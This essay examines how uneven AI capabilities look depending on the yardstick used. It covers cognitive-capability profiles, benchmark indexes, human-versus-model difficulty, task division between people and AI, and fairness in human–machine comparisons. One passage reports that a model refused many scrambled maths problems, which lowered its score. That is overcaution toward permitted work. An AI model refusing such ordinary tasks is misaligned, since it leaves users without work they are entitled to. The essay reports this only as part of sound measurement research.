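Even if models improve together, each could be much better at some things than others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026, estimated eight abilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI. It found that the systems differed in overall level, but their profiles across these abilities had a "remarkably similar" shape.

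The AI systems were generally strongest at factual memory, language and social understanding. They were weakest at planning actions, reasoning about how actions achieve goals, and keeping track of objects. On the study's logarithmic scale, the systems' average score ranged from 5.59 for factual memory to 0.29 for keeping track of objects. The systems' overall averages across abilities differed much less, from about 2.6 to 3.7.

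If we measure each system by its distance from the group's average on each ability, most of this unevenness disappears, but not all of it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 0.7 above the group's average overall but about 2.3 above it in planning actions, where it is far ahead of every other system.

The shared shape might partly come from the rating scale. The study modelled its scales on ADeLe's, but it doesn't assume that a 4 for memory is as demanding as a 4 for planning. If the memory ratings were too high, every system would appear to have a peak in memory. Comparing the systems only with each other removes this kind of error, because it affects them all equally.

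The sample was also narrow, with models from only two companies, and the three from OpenAI were all small (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). The leading models of late 2026 show clearer differences in their strengths and weaknesses, some of which don't show up in a single overall score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such score. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty by comparing models that took more than one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

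Epoch tested models on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standard it expects of its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared their successors, which roughly tied on Epoch's index but differed more on the work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on those tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

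Assuming the tasks and marking stayed the same, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in this comparison and OpenAI's didn't improve, even though both had risen on the index. An index score can therefore summarize a model's benchmark results well without predicting how well the model does a particular job.

Another test of work ranked the same two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was bad at software engineering. Since each model is better than the other at some tasks, no rescaling can make both models' performance look even across tasks.

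Models can also have different strengths within what seems to be one ability. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to produce as many distinct, sensible ideas as they could. Scores on general and scientific questions correlated at 0.76, so one score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. Anthropic's models did better on science than their general scores suggested, while OpenAI's gains in general creativity carried over less well to science. Another language model judged the ideas, so some of the difference may reflect its preferences.

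AI systems therefore look fairly, but not completely, smooth when we measure them against each other. The similarities are clearest among related models on standard benchmarks, and weaker among leading models from rival companies doing less standard work.

### Do people and machines find the same things hard?

If people and machines ranked tasks in the same order of difficulty, judging models by the human order would distort little, because a model that failed easy tasks and passed hard ones would be uneven on both scales. If the two orders were unrelated, a model could look very jagged to people but be perfectly orderly on a machine scale, like Model B in the invented table.

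In an early study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder. But the models also failed some of the easiest questions, so people could not trust them completely at any level of difficulty.

Much of the work that estimates difficulty from AI results finds weaker agreement with other measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared their machine-based difficulties with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with machine difficulty at 0.49 on one set of school maths problems but at −0.08 on a set of competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between people's difficulty ratings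 for maths problems and the difficulties it estimated from 35 models' answers.

A school grade or a count of steps is only a rough guide to what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used real students' results on medical, English-language and American college-entrance exams. They asked 21 models and model settings to estimate how hard students would find each question. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, and the models agreed more with each other than with the students. Difficulty estimated from which questions the models got right matched the students' results even less.

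Part of this disagreement may come from the tests being too easy for the models. If nearly every model answers two questions correctly, it is hard to tell which one is easier. With about 20 models, many questions will have the same number of correct answers. The low correlation could then mean that most questions were easy for the models, rather than that the models had a different order of difficulty.

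Counting how much a model writes before answering avoids some of this problem, as it did with o1. Andrea de Varda and colleagues did this for seven kinds of reasoning problem in *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025). Models generally wrote more on problems that took people longer, both among problems of the same kind and across kinds.

These results are compatible. Reasoning models may need more computation for many of the problems that take people more effort, and still get different problems wrong than people do. Complaints about jaggedness are usually about wrong answers, because users see those but don't see how much computation a right answer took.

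Human and model failures agree only weakly, so some jaggedness may come from measuring models against human difficulty. It is unclear how much, because rough measures of human difficulty and easy tests both make the agreement look weaker than it is. Weak agreement also doesn't show that a model's performance would be even if tasks were ranked by their difficulty for that model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have different strengths whether or not people find the same tasks hard.

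### Weaknesses that every model shares

A scale built only from AI results can hide a weakness that all models share. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

On a machine-based scale, these would be very hard questions. Failing them wouldn't make a model look jagged, just as failing to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head doesn't make a person look jagged on a human scale. GPT-5.5 would even appear relatively strong at this kind of vision, since it did better than the other five models.

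Item response theory can't measure exactly how hard a question is if every model fails it. In the invented table, all three models fail to sort the words in reverse. The results show that the task is probably beyond Model C's ability, but not how far beyond. In the Rasch model, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite unless the researcher adds an assumption to keep it finite. Such questions also add nothing to a principal component analysis, because all the models get the same result.

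The few correct answers in the visual test didn't form a clear order either. The six models mostly succeeded on different questions, so a stronger model couldn't always answer the questions a weaker one could. With so few successes, some of this may be luck.

Like any extrinsic difficulty, a machine-based scale depends on which models are in the group. If a new model answered 90% of the visual questions correctly, the other six would have an obvious weakness by comparison.

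## If jaggedness depends on a human yardstick, is it any less real?

Difficulty scales depend on who is in the comparison group, whether they are built from human or AI results. That doesn't by itself mean a model's jaggedness is only a by-product of the comparison, because many real properties are relative to something else.

Chocolate, for example, is poisonous to dogs. Dogs break down theobromine, one of its ingredients, much more slowly than people do, so an amount that a person eats safely can kill a small dog. Whether a food is poisonous depends on the species eating it, but chocolate would still be poisonous to dogs even if every owner and vet believed it was safe.

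Philosophers call a property *intrinsic* if a thing has it regardless of anything else, and *relational* if it depends on something else. A key's shape is intrinsic, while fitting the front door is relational. If the landlord changes the lock, the tenant can't get in because the key no longer fits, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

Some relational properties depend on what people think. A coat, for example, is fashionable only while enough people like it.

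The word "jagged" can refer to either kind of property. Mollick described jaggedness as a poor fit between what AI can do and people's intuitions about difficulty. If users learned exactly which tasks a model fails, this kind of jaggedness would disappear, even though neither the model's abilities nor their own had changed. By contrast, the jaggedness index compares a model's scores with human scores, so the jaggedness it measures is more like being poisonous to dogs. Everyone could wrongly believe that a model's lead over people is the same in law as in medicine.

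The index would change if people got better at mental arithmetic, but once a researcher has picked the group of people and the tasks, its value isn't a matter of opinion. Even if there is no fact about unevenness apart from a yardstick, as the no-fact claim holds, there can still be facts about unevenness by a given yardstick. Similarly, a Canadian is foreign only in relation to some other country, but it is a fact that a Canadian is foreign in Japan.

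### Does a single capability depend on a description?

Even a single score depends on a choice about how to test. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that nobody can test whether a model can do something without first choosing an *operationalisation construct*, which is a way of producing test questions together with a rule for what counts as success. In their example, a tester wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester could hand him a series of vases or ask him to list the features that reveal a forgery, and he might do well on one test and badly on the other.

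The tester also has to choose the background conditions. For Kevin, these include the lighting and how long he gets to look at each vase. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word of the answer.

Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Without assuming that models have intentions, they count an output as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. The tester discards outputs like this one and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of background conditions.

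This definition can remove a low point from a model's profile. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on scrambled maths problems mainly because it refused to answer many of them. A model that attempts 50 out of 100 problems and solves 48 scores 48%, but it succeeds in 96% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin would treat the second figure as better evidence of what the model can do, though they warn against relying on it when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

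How we describe a model's abilities can also create or hide unevenness. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a film review is positive for 95% of romantic comedies and 65% of horror films. A single test with equal numbers of each would give a score of 80%, hiding the gap that separate tests would show. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test questions, not as a score on a named benchmark, but someone still has to decide which questions are similar.

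None of this requires asking what people find hard, and it doesn't make capabilities unreal. The question "Can this bridge carry a lorry?" has no definite answer until someone states the lorry's weight, but after that the answer depends on the bridge. If jaggedness were unreal just because it needs a description, a model's ability to add would be unreal too.

### Dividing the work

The best reason to keep the human yardstick is that people and AI systems work together. Morris and colleagues chose a human baseline for their index because many safety and usability concerns involve differences between what people and models can do. In Coey's model of production, these differences affect the result of a job. The success rates on its separate tasks are multiplied together, and a manager gives each task to whoever does it better, if the job is easy enough to divide.

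The table applies this to a job in which two tasks must both succeed. The numbers are invented percentage chances of success. Working alone, each of the three models completes the whole job 36% of the time, as often as the person does.

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Range of raw scores | Range relative to the person | Success with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 | – |
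| Matching model | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 36% |
| Even model | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 54% |
| Opposite model | 40 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 81% |

The matching model and the opposite model have equally uneven raw scores, but the first adds nothing to the person's work and the second more than doubles the success rate. Raw unevenness can't explain that difference, because the models differ only in where their strengths fall compared with the person's. Human-relative jaggedness therefore has an effect that an employer could measure by counting finished jobs.

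The same arithmetic applies to a team of two AI models. Unevenness matters relative to whoever else is available to do the work. For now that is often a person, which makes the human yardstick useful but not special. The relevant person is the actual colleague, who may be nothing like the average adult in a benchmark.

The benefit also depends on how the job divides. Coey notes that the manager of a messy job may only be able to assign tasks in bundles. Suppose a longer job has two tasks of each type in the table. If the manager gives both tasks of the first type to the person and both of the second type to the opposite model, the job succeeds 66% of the time. If each bundle contains one task of each type, the person and the model are equally likely to complete any bundle, and the job succeeds only 13% of the time however the manager assigns them. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs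 so that they divide more neatly, because AI makes that more profitable.

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that very jagged AI will tend to complement workers, while smoother AI may have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. The matching model is an extreme case of smooth AI. Adding it to the person achieves nothing, so an employer would use it only to replace the person.

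### Errors that users can't foresee

To divide the work well, a manager needs to know who is better at each task. In the table, the person finds the first task much easier than the second. A manager who assumes the same task is easier for AI might give the first task to the opposite model and the second to the person. The job would then succeed only 16% of the time, less than half as often as if either had done both tasks alone.

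Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, focuses on users' lack of information about where an AI is likely to be wrong. In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. Its expected error is small near one of these points and largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users may know how good the AI is on average, but they can't tell where the gaps are.

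Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average span under someone crossing the bridge is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can't see the spans and considers an average above 6 metres too risky should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average seems safe. Similarly, a benchmark that gives each gap equal weight will understate how often users meet large errors.

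In Gans's formula, using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the expected error divided by the user's tolerance for error, and not using it is worth 0. Errors average one-sixth of the span's length, so a 6-metre limit corresponds to a tolerance of 1. For the bridge, the results are:

- A user who relies on the AI for everything gets 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task.
- A user who can see the spans, and relies on the AI only on the short ones, gets 1 − 2/6 on a fifth of the tasks and 0 on the rest, or about +0.13 per task.

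The AI and the user's own skills are the same in both cases, but the second user has better information, which turns a loss into a gain. Gans compares this to an option, because an uneven AI can be worth having even if its average performance is too poor to rely on, as long as the user can choose when to use it.

The yardstick here is human information rather than skill. In the model, people's ability to do the tasks themselves affects only the value of not using the AI, which is the same for every task. The AI's unevenness comes from the gaps in its knowledge and would exist whatever people found difficult. Gans measures it without reference to people, by how much the gaps vary relative to their average length. Doubling the number of known points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which reduces the errors but leaves this relative unevenness unchanged.

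But the model assumes that tasks lie on a line, with similar tasks close together. In practice, users have to judge similarity themselves, and may go by how similar the tasks seem to a person. Human ideas about tasks could therefore still affect which errors surprise users. Gans also assumes that the known points are scattered at random, but real training data may have gaps that users can learn to recognise.

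### Do people mind errors on easy tasks more?

If people judge AI by their own sense of difficulty, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 577 American adults and preregistered hypotheses. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams like those in project plans. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

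Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. It made sense to bid more if they thought the tool was more likely to succeed. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.161). Difficulty may still have a small effect, but probably not one as large as the six-cent difference between one error and five.

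However, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. How hard a task is for humans may therefore influence beliefs about AI, especially among people who know little about it, without much affecting what most people will pay to use it.

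Anthis and colleagues suggest separating how closely a tool's pattern of errors matches users' expectations from how easily they can see it. Calculators are very unlike people, but users rely on them because they know what calculators can do. In the experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams was probably about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. This fits Gans's idea that information matters more than resemblance to people, but it doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't compare obvious error patterns with obscure ones. The average bids also can't show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less on simple ones and more on complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged.

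### Unfair comparisons

A useful comparison with people can still be unfair in practice. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows (*competence*) from what it does when someone tests it (*performance*). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare for longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them puppet shows in which unsupported objects float. They seem to know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands.

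Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the test to each. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance.

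Another supposed difference between people and networks came from the choice of pictures. People can recognise an object from a small part of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the part shrinks below a certain size. The networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same pictures, which researchers had chosen by testing people. When other researchers chose pictures by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

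*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a similar reversal for language models. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested.

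They also criticise *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it solves a problem differently from people. If a model has a general method for addition that works on new numbers, it can add, however unfamiliar the method is. This objection is relevant to how strange a model's inner workings are, but it doesn't change the model's profile of scores.

Comparisons between AI and people sometimes get the people wrong. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, critics often say that image-recognition networks need vast numbers of examples, while a child can learn from one. Buckner replies that a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes receives some 6,000 views of it, at about ten images per second, and that the brain may replay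 them many times during sleep. He estimates that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count. One is clearly too low, though the exact number is uncertain because nobody knows which views and replays contribute to learning.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and question the assumption that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks originally meant for people. Millière and Rathkopf think research presumably has to start by comparing models with people, but they object to treating human ways of thinking as requirements for having an ability. They write that whether the human yardstick is appropriate "depends on how the yardstick is used".

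These criticisms discredit comparisons that treat a low score as proof of inability when the model had worse instructions, fewer options or less chance to work through the problem. They also discredit comparisons with imaginary people who learn from a single example, but they don't discredit a difference that remains after a fair test. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether they were the same. People did better, and the only possible answers were "same" and "different", so neither poor human eyesight nor a restrictive list of labels could explain the result. It may not apply to later kinds of AI.

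Explaining a failure can also move a low point in a profile to a different skill without removing it. Millière and Rathkopf discuss language models that did well on analogies between strings of letters, such as changing "MNO" in the same way that "ABC" changes to "ABE". The models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did poorly without a tool. If they are right, the failure shows that the models were bad at counting, not that they were bad at analogies.

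An unfair test of competence can still be a good measure of performance. If a company's staff will never put examples in their prompts, the company needs to know how well the AI does without them. In Coey's model, a task should go to whichever person or machine does it better under the conditions of the job, even if the other would do better under ideal conditions. But if the AI fails, the company shouldn't conclude that it can't do the task, because it might succeed with a better prompt.

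Corrections to studies comparing models with people count against the idea that human-relative jaggedness is just a matter of opinion. Researchers overturned an earlier finding by giving the models examples. They could do so only because the comparison has a factual answer, which the first study got wrong.
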